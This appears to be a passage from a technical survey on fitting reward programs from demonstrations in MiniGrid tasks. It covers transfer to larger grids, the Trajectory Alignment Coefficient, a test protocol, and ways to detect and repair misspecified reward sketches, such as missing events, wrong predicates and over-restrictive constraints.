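In KeyCorridor, constraints that relate one hole to another made training steadier in the 2021 paper but slowed it down in the 2022 paper. Zhou and Li suggest that the constraints had ruled out some good values. Both results could be true, because the fitting algorithm and the details of the program had both changed. The difference could also be noise, since training runs in environments with sparse rewards can vary a lot and neither paper gives the number of random seeds behind its curves.

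Even if the 2022 result is right, it isn't a good reason to drop these constraints, because it describes an agent that trained while the algorithm was still fitting the numbers. If that agent had started to pick up and drop the key repeatedly, its attempts would have differed from the expert's, which would have pushed the algorithm to change the numbers. When the designer trains a new agent on the finished program, nothing corrects such a loop.

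### Moving to a larger environment

The main reason to want a reward program, and not just the agent trained with it, is to reuse it elsewhere. Zhou and Li fitted programs in small environments, then kept the fitted numbers fixed and used the programs to train new agents in larger ones. They took the DoorKey program from an 8 × 8 grid to a 16 × 16 grid, and the KeyCorridor program to 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 grids. In both papers, the new agents needed fewer frames than agents trained on the default reward. The ObstructedMaze program also transferred from two rooms to nine, though the choice of sketch mattered there.

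In the test with random fillings, the 2022 paper reports a weaker result for the larger KeyCorridor environment, labelled S4R4, where the learned filling needed about as many frames as the default reward. The number after R in MiniGrid's names is the number of rows of rooms, and the program was fitted with three. If S4R4 isn't a misprint for S4R3, the extra row added doors while the program's limit on rewarded doors stayed the same, which could explain the weaker result. But the 2021 paper reports a clear advantage for the learned filling under the same label, so this explanation is uncertain.

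Size alone can also cause trouble. Suppose the fitted program pays 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.5 for unlocking the door and 1 for the goal, and subtracts 0.175 for dropping the key. The loop constraint is violated, but only by 0.025. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that picks up and drops the key forever collects about 1.34. The alternative is to keep the key and finish:

| Grid | Steps from key to door | Steps from key to goal | Value of finishing | Value of the loop |
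|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 12 | 1.56 | 1.34 |
| Large | 20 | 40 | 1.28 | 1.34 |

The best policy finishes the task in the small grid, but in the large one the goal is further away and discounting makes it worth less, so the best policy is to play with the key. A designer who tested only in the small grid would miss this problem.

### What other groups have found

All these results come from the method's two inventors, and there seems to be no independent replication. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* criticises the 2022 version, but on grounds of convenience, because a user has to supply a new structure for each task and the algorithm learns only the hole values.

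The closest outside evidence comes from a study that used structure without demonstrations. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write complete reward machines for MiniGrid tasks, including the code that detects events. Their agents received the machine's rewards in addition to the default reward. In DoorKey, these agents did better than the same learning algorithm without the machine, with or without a curiosity bonus, and better than a language model that chose actions directly. In KeyCorridor and two other hard tasks, they came close to a perfect score while the alternatives learned nothing. Each result is an average over three seeds.

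This result casts some doubt on the need for demonstrations, because the numbers that worked were a language model's guesses. But these agents had an advantage that Zhou and Li's lacked. At every step they received a description of the machine's current state, encoded as a list of numbers, so they knew which stage of the task they had reached. When Creus Castanver and colleagues removed this information in another grid world, where one agent had to learn several tasks at once, the agent still learned from the rewards but struggled. To learn whether demonstrations are worth collecting, someone would have to fill Zhou and Li's KeyCorridor sketch with a language model's guesses and compare the result with the fitted numbers, using the same agent.

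It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond grid worlds. In MiniGrid, a predicate can read the exact state of the door. A robot with a camera has to guess, and even rare mistakes can distort the reward. If a detector wrongly reports `unlock_door` on 1% of steps and the reward for unlocking is 0.5, an agent collects about 1 point from false alarms in 200 steps. The program therefore rewards the agent for taking longer. Zhou and Li didn't test their programs with unreliable predicates.

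### Comparing the program with a person's ranking

Training agents is slow, and some faults are visible without it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of trajectories. For every pair of trajectories that the person has compared, the designer checks which one gets the higher total reward. The coefficient is

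σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Here are five DoorKey attempts, ranked from best to worst as a sensible person would judge them, with their undiscounted totals under four rewards. The first program comes from the section on constraints, and fillings A and B from the section on demonstrations.

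| Attempt | Program with the key loop | Filling A | Filling B | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| Solves it after dropping the key once | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.96 |
| Runs out of time after unlocking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Runs out of time holding the key | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Picks up and drops the key 50 times, then runs out of time | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
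| Coefficient | 0 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The coefficient reveals the loop only because somebody thought to include the last attempt. Without that attempt, the first program would agree with the person on five of six pairs and score 0.67.

The default reward has a higher coefficient than filling B, but the other columns show that agents learn slowly from it. The coefficient measures agreement and is a poor guide to how easy a reward is to learn from.

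Filling B is filling A plus potential-based shaping. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping cannot change the coefficient if the trajectories being compared have the same distribution of starting states. But their proof assumes that attempts never end, and a DoorKey attempt can run out of time while the agent is holding the key, which leaves part of the shaping in the total. With time limits like this, a designer who sees a modest difference in the coefficient should look at the pairs that disagree.

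A person doesn't have to rank many trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food and water, by scoring 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and with 25 trajectories the correlation was 0.93. They took the trajectories from agents at different stages of training to make them varied. A dozen flawless demonstrations would be much less informative, because there would be hardly any differences between them to rank.

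In the same study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning compared pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. But the ranking came from the task's true score, so the participants had better information than a real expert might give them.

Setting numbers from scratch is closer to what the designer of a sketch does. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft between two flags. Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% otherwise. The groups had only six and five members, and results within each varied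 widely. Even with the coefficient, practitioners changed the weights 44 times on average.

The researchers then fitted the weights automatically by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient on 148 comparisons. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the game's own reward. A high coefficient is therefore not a substitute for testing the reward program by training an agent on it.

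If the environment has a trusted default reward, the designer can use it in place of the person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for five reward-learning methods on three simulated movement tasks. The scores range from −0.01 to 0.88, and no method is best on all three tasks.

### A short test protocol

The cheapest checks come first, since they can save a training run:

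1. **Replay.** Run the finished program on 12 to 25 varied trajectories, including failures, loops and half-finished attempts. Have someone rank them without seeing the rewards, then compute the coefficient and read through every pair that disagrees. Check the constraints on the final numbers too.
2. **Train new agents.** Freeze the program and start from scratch with at least five seeds. If two rewards are equally good, the chance that all three runs of one beat all three runs of the other is 1 in 20. With five runs each, it is 1 in 252. For each reward function, Muslimani and colleagues used five seeds, five saved versions of each agent and five attempts per version, 125 attempts in all.
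3. **Plot two curves.** Show the program's own reward next to the success rate. If the first keeps rising while the second falls, the agent has found something that pays better than the task.
4. **Replace the numbers.** Train on the same program with a person's best guess, a language model's guess and a few random fillings. If the guesses do as well as the fitted values, the demonstrations weren't needed.
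5. **Replace the demonstrations.** Refit with one demonstration, with half of them, and with recordings of random behaviour. Compare the agents, not the numbers.
6. **Change the algorithm and the environment.** Use a second learning algorithm, then a larger grid, then one with more doors or keys. Change size and number of objects separately, because they break programs in different ways.
7. **Add errors to the predicates.** Make them miss some events and invent others, at roughly the rate expected in use.

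## When the fixed structure is wrong

When a completed program fails these tests, its numbers or its structure may be wrong, and demonstrations can improve only the numbers. A structure is misspecified if no way of filling its holes gives the reward the designer wants. Nobody can check this directly because that reward isn't written down. Whether a structure is misspecified can also depend on the environment. For example, a structure that suits a small maze may not suit a large one.

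### How a structure can go wrong

The sketch may be missing an event. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about", and the same is true of lists of events. If the expert avoids a sleeping dog but the sketch has no line for dogs, the program gives a route past the dog the same reward as an otherwise identical route without one.

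An event predicate may fire at the wrong time. In MiniGrid, the same action opens and closes doors. A predicate for `open_door` that checks only for this action in front of a door fires in both cases, so the program can't reward opening a door without also rewarding closing it.

The program may lack memory. The plain KeyCorridor machine had no counters, so it gave the same reward for the twentieth door as for the first. No single reward value can encourage opening the first two doors and ignore the rest.

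The program may also require an order that the expert doesn't follow. Suppose a machine for ObstructedMaze rewards unlocking the door only after the agent has picked up the key and then moved the ball away from the door. The expert moves the ball first and then fetches the key, which is sensible because the agent can carry only one object. Moving the ball first doesn't change the machine's state. The machine advances when the expert picks up the key, but then gets stuck because the expert has already moved the ball. It gives no reward when the expert unlocks the door, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about that reward.

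A limit may be right only for the environment size used in training. The KeyCorridor program rewards the nth door only if n × (?5 − ?8) < ?2. With ?2 at 0.5, a difference of 0.2 between the other two holes rewards two doors, which may be about right for a corridor with three. Rewarding twenty doors out of thirty requires a difference just below 0.025, but the program would then reward all three doors in the small corridor, so no single filling of the holes suits both.

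Finally, a constraint may exclude the right values. The 2022 appendix by Zhou and Li seems to contain an example. Its weaker list of constraints for ObstructedMaze, which restricts only signs, has one line that requires ?3 to be at most 0 and another, captioned "Penalize meaningless move", that requires it to be at least 0. Together they allow only 0, so ?3 could not be a penalty whatever the demonstrations were. This is probably a misprint, since the full list has "at most 0" on both lines.

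### Why the fit looks fine

A fitting algorithm searches for the best program that the fixed structure allows. Zhou and Li relaxed their objective in 2021, so their algorithm returns a program even when the sketch allows no good one.

Take the wet-tile walks again, where nine dry walks out of ten gave ?w = 4.2. This time the expert doesn't mind water at all. A dog sleeps beside the wet tile, and the expert would give up 4.2 points to avoid passing it. The right reward is

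−(number of steps) − 4.2 × (times passing the dog),

but the sketch still has only a hole for wet tiles.

Anyone who steps on the wet tile also passes the dog, so the two counts are equal on every walk. With ?w = 4.2, the sketch gives each walk the same total as the right reward, so the fit is as good as it could be. A thousand walks narrow the plausible range to between 4.0 and 4.4, as before. The estimate is precise, but it is the penalty for passing the dog, which the sketch wrongly assigns to the wet tile.

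Then the dog moves to the dry route:

| Position of the dog | Reward | Dry route | Wet route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the wet tile | Right reward | −6 | −8.2 |
| Beside the wet tile | Fitted program | −6 | −8.2 |
| On the dry route | Right reward | −10.2 | −4 |
| On the dry route | Fitted program | −6 | −8.2 |

The expert would now take the wet route 99.8% of the time. An agent that maximises the fitted program takes the dry route and passes the dog on every walk. If the dog goes home instead, the agent still makes a two-step detour around a puddle that the expert doesn't mind.

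The earlier checks don't help here, because they only test whether the data determine the holes already in the sketch. If the sketch also had a hole ?d for passing the dog, the data would determine only the sum, ?w + ?d = 4.2. The designer would see two flat likelihood curves and know that the data didn't determine how to divide the 4.2 between water and the dog. Leaving out ?d attributes all 4.2 to water without alerting the designer.

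Few correlations are this perfect. Suppose the dog is there on half the days. The expert stays dry on 90% of those days, but on only 12% of the others, when the wet route is simply two steps shorter. Over all days the expert stays dry 51% of the time, and the best value of ?w is 2.04:

| Days | Expert stays dry | Fitted program predicts |
|---|---|---|
| With the dog | 90% | 51% |
| Without the dog | 12% | 51% |
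| All | 51% | 51% |

The value inferred for the hole reflects an average of two very different habits. An agent that follows these predictions steps on the wet tile as often as the expert does, but on the wrong days. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed that matching an expert's average feature counts is enough to imitate the expert when the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Here, an agent can match the counts of steps and wet tiles and still do badly, because the expert's reward depends on something else.

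### Measuring whether any hypothesis fits

Most methods for learning rewards compare hypotheses with one another, so one hypothesis always ranks highest. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead estimated whether any of the hypotheses explained what a person did.

They worked with a robot arm that carries a cup while a person nearby corrects it by pushing. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from their body and happens to lower it a little. If the robot's reward depends only on the arm's height above the table, a robot using an ordinary learning rule will infer that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

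The method compares the push with the weakest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the actual push, u* is the weakest equivalent push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can move, in this case seven. If someone who wants the arm lower pushes almost straight down with a strength of 1.1, where 1 would have been enough, β̂ is about 17. If the person pushes mostly sideways with a strength of 3, and a downward push of 1 would have lowered the arm just as far, β̂ is about 0.4. Such a low value suggests that the person was correcting something other than the arm's height. The robot changes its weights in proportion to the probability that the push concerned a feature it has, so a low β̂ leads to a smaller change.

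To find out what values of β̂ to expect, the researchers had 12 people deliberately correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn during these runs. They then recalculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's reward. β̂ was significantly higher when the reward contained the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to 0 when it didn't. But the pushes that the reward couldn't explain still changed the features it contained, so learning from all of them would have taught the robot things that people didn't intend.

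In a second experiment, 12 people corrected a robot arm that learned as it went. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's reward contained the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, the arm ended up closer to the desired behaviour if it estimated β̂ than if it trusted every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the experiment found no significant difference. Participants reported less unintended learning when the arm estimated β̂, but they didn't feel that it had done the task better or understood it better, as one would expect from a method that reduces learning without finding out what the person wanted.

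#### When avoiding a person looks like avoiding a laptop

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers compared 19 combinations of weights, each with nine levels of confidence from 0.01 to 100, by calculating

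P(trajectory | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × θ · Φ(trajectory)),

where Φ contains the feature totals, θ the weights (here costs) and β the confidence. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 came from 1,500 sampled trajectories. All the weight vectors have the same length, so large weights can't stand in for high confidence. If every combination of weights fits best at a low β, none of them explains the demonstration.

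| Instruction | Feature in the reward? | Single demonstrations | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 gave high confidence in the right weights | Right weights, with lower confidence |
| Keep away from your body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Even more clearly low |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some gave high confidence in "keep away from the laptop" | Low confidence, with the laptop slightly ahead |
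| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | Several weights seemed likely | Right weights, with fairly high confidence |

The different starting position caused the same problem as the dog. Some people moved the cup away from their body along a route that also avoided the laptop. From one such demonstration, the method inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest route around their body and ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations kept the confidence low when the researchers pooled all 12.

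More demonstrations helped because they differed. If all 12 people had avoided the laptop by accident, pooling their demonstrations would presumably have strengthened the wrong conclusion, just as it strengthened the right one when people avoided the laptop on purpose.

Confidence can also be low when the reward has the right feature, as with the table instruction. The robot's feature sums the distance from the table over the whole movement, so the best trajectory drops to the table at once and then moves along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked poor, and it took several to make the intention clear. Bobu and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

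They worry most that a richer set of hypotheses nearly always contains one that fits. A sketch with few holes has an advantage here because its rigid structure is more likely to fail visibly. In a sketch whose rewards are all holes, the sizes of the fitted values serve the same purpose as β. If a likelihood fit pushes them all towards 0, the program explains very little of what the expert does. The sizes are less informative with Zhou and Li's algorithms, because other parts of the objective also affect them.

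### Three sketches for ObstructedMaze

A structure can also fail when nothing is missing in the environment where the designer fits it. Zhou and Li compared three symbolic reward machines for ObstructedMaze in 2022:

| Machine | Rewrites past rewards after an unlocking? | Extra limit |
|---|---|---|
| SRM1 | Yes | None |
| SRM2 | No | Once the rewards for opening and unlocking doors exceed ?2, it stops paying for exploration |
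| SRM3 | No | None |

They fitted all three machines in the two-room maze, where rewriting past rewards, the most elaborate part of the design, helped SRM1 do best. When they used the completed machines to train new agents in the nine-room maze, the rewriting hurt performance, and SRM1 did worse than both other machines.

Zhou and Li suggest that the rewriting makes rewards too sparse in the large maze. An agent there probably explores more between doors, so SRM1 cancels more of its exploration rewards. SRM2's extra limit can't be the main reason for the difference, since SRM3 lacks it and also beat SRM1.

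Another possible reason is that the machine can only rewrite rewards that the training algorithm still has stored. If the agent takes much longer to get from one door to the next in the large maze, the algorithm may already have learned from the old rewards. Zhou and Li don't test either explanation. Doing so would require varying the distance between doors and the amount of storage separately.

The comparison also affects how much weight to give the transfer result. The main 2022 experiment in nine rooms uses SRM2, although SRM1 was better in two rooms. Zhou and Li probably chose SRM2 because of its results in the large maze. If so, its advantage over the default reward there is somewhat overstated. In 2021, Zhou and Li used the sketch that rewrites rewards for their nine-room result, and it still beat the default reward. But a designer who compared the three structures only in the small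 maze would have picked the worst one for the large maze.

### Finding the fault

Some faults show up as soon as the designer runs the unfinished sketch on the demonstrations. If the expert unlocks a door and the output contains no reward for it, either the predicate missed the event or the machine's current state required a different one. A machine that never reaches its final state on a successful demonstration has the wrong order or lacks a transition. The designer can also look for fitted values at the edge of a constraint. If a value moves a long way when the designer removes the constraint and refits, either the data conflict with the constraint or they contain too little evidence to determine the value. In both cases, the designer should check that the constraint is right.

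A missing event is harder to find. One way is to compare the sketch with a more flexible reward, such as a neural network that receives the full state. In the walks where the dog is there half the time, the fitted sketch gives the expert's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 50%, while a reward that can use the dog's position gives them 71%. A gap like this means that the state contains something useful that the program ignores. The designer should measure the gap on demonstrations that weren't used to fit either reward, because a neural network can memorise ten recordings.

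Zhou and Li's algorithms already train a neural reward, but it is a poor standard for checking the program. In the 2022 version, training pulls the neural reward towards the program, which hides part of the difference between them. The neural reward also penalises the wet route at the fork, whereas a correct program penalises it at the tile, so comparing the two rewards step by step would make a correct program look faulty. Comparing the probabilities that two separately fitted rewards give to whole demonstrations avoids this problem.

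The overall average can't show where the fit fails, because fitting makes the prediction match that average. In the dog example, the prediction of 51% is right over all days but badly wrong on each kind of day. The designer has to split the demonstrations by a factor that isn't in the program, such as the layout, the expert or the time of day, and look for groups in which the errors all have the same sign.

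Fitting groups of demonstrations separately shows the same thing in the values of the holes. Days with the dog give ?w = 4.2 and days without it give 0, so ?w can't just be the expert's dislike of water. Fitting one walk at a time would be useless here, because a single dry walk pushes ?w towards infinity and a single wet one towards minus infinity. Fitting demonstrations individually works better when each contains many decisions, as a long arm movement does.

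#### Measuring what the recordings leave out

Sometimes the missing factor isn't in the recorded state, so a neural network can't use it either. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. An equally good explanation is that the doctors are right and the records are incomplete.

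Their method takes the second view and measures how much information would have to be missing. It fits one reward to all the demonstrations, freezes it, and then searches for the smallest adjustment to that reward in each demonstration that makes the expert's actions look nearly optimal. The adjustments are smooth bumps at a limited number of places in the state space, and a penalty keeps them few and small. Their average size measures how much is missing. In the dog example, the shared value of 2.04 would have to rise by about 2.2 on days with the dog and fall by about 2.0 on the other days.

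Benac and colleagues first tested this on simulated navigation with 500 demonstrations per task. The expert knew whether to turn left or right at certain points, but the recordings contained only positions. Ordinary IRL correctly predicted nearly every action away from these points. In the task with one turning point, its accuracy near that point was only 68%, and the adjustments raised it to 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 in that task and 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, but 2.7 when two independent facts did. The adjustments also formed groups that matched the hidden facts, which would help a designer decide where to look first.

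In a simulator of cancer treatment, the average adjustment rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition. In real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the adjustment was 13.7 when the data included only the time. Adding measurements that barely predict treatment changed it to 13.6, while adding all the recorded measurements reduced it to 5.6. Nobody knows the right answer for the real patients, but this pattern is what one would expect if the method works.

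The method treats an expert's careless actions as signs of missing information, so a sloppy expert would make a good sketch look incomplete. Benac and colleagues also expect it to have trouble when the state has many dimensions. And it needs behaviour that the shared reward can't explain. When the dog always sleeps beside the wet tile, a penalty for wet tiles fully explains the behaviour, so the method has nothing to adjust.

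#### Asking about the likely suspects

If two events always occur together, the demonstrations can't be used to separate them, and someone has to think of the missing one. The designer can start by asking the expert, a colleague or a language model for a list of things that might matter in the task, and then count each of them in the demonstrations. If the dog is on the list, its count will match the wet tile's, and the designer will know that a test is needed.

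Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, automate part of this. They observe that people keep a feature steady if they are paying attention to it. If a cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the person either doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show it. They simulate agents that do and don't care about each feature to estimate how much variation to expect in each case. The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

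In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people each responded to three kinds of request for new demonstrations. When the robot named the neglected feature, their demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed them its current behaviour. The effect is small, but it suggests people don't reliably work out what is missing by watching a robot.

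Merker and colleagues assume that the list already includes the right features, and they use a language model to remove irrelevant ones. A designer can use their method to find out that nobody has shown how to treat the laptop, but the method can't identify a feature that is missing from the list, such as a dog.

A layout that puts the two events on different routes can settle which one is the reason. With the dog moved to the dry route, the expert would take the wet route with probability 99.8% if the dog is the reason and 10% if the water is. One walk on the wet route therefore favours the dog by 10 to 1, and two favour it by 100 to 1. More walks in the original layout would not change the odds, even if a million were recorded.

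### Repairing the sketch

The designer can usually repair a missing event by adding a line with a new hole. The designer should then refit every hole, because the old values include some of the missing event's effect. If the dog is there half the time, adding ?d and refitting changes ?w from 2.04 to 0.

The designer can decide whether to keep the new hole by comparing the total log-likelihood with and without it. The usual 95% cutoff for one extra number is an improvement of 1.92. In the dog example, with ten walks split evenly between the two kinds of day, adding the hole improves the log-likelihood by about 3.5 on average, so it often passes. But if the designer tests 20 irrelevant events, about one will pass by chance. A designer who tries many candidates should confirm the winner on new demonstrations.

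Other faults need changes to the code. A bad predicate needs a more precise test, and missing memory needs a counter or another machine state. If experts do two steps in either order, the machine needs a path for each order. If a limit fails at another size, the designer can make it depend on the number of doors, or give it its own hole and fit the program in corridors of different lengths.

Each new hole also needs its own evidence. If no demonstration can separate ?w from ?d, the designer still won't know what the expert wants after adding ?d. But adding it replaces a hidden mistake with an ambiguity the designer can see, and the designer can then choose values that are safe either way, such as a full penalty for both.

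### Can people find the mistake by reading?

Supporters of reward programs can reply that every method makes assumptions, and that a wrong assumption in a program is at least written down where someone can correct it. A neural reward trained on the original walks would also fail to distinguish the dog from the water. But someone who knows the expert can read the sketch's line about wet tiles and object that the expert has never minded water, and they couldn't spot that mistake by reading a neural network's weights.

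The argument is strongest for faults that appear in a specific line of the program. Anyone who knows ObstructedMaze can see that a machine requiring the key before the ball will reject a sensible solution. GRACE's reward programs for the two-door task ignored the required order, and its inventors could identify the error and suggest a fix.

Even then, reading often isn't enough. The DoorKey constraint that probably has the wrong sign appears in both of Zhou and Li's papers, beside a caption that gives its intended meaning. Nothing in SRM1's code shows that it will do worse than simpler machines in nine rooms. And when an event is left out, there is no line to read, so the reader has to notice that it's missing.

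Experiments from earlier sections also suggest that readable rewards help most when people can see what the rewards do. Booth and colleagues' experts often got a reward of just four numbers wrong, and people in Muslimani and colleagues' study picked the better of two reward functions far more often when they could also see how well each one ranked example trajectories.

Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in working sketches and asking people to find them. One group would get only the code, another would get only videos of the trained agent, and a third would get the code, the videos, and the rewards for a few artificial trajectories. Comparing missing events with wrong ones would be especially useful, since the case for readable programs is weakest when the fault is an omission.
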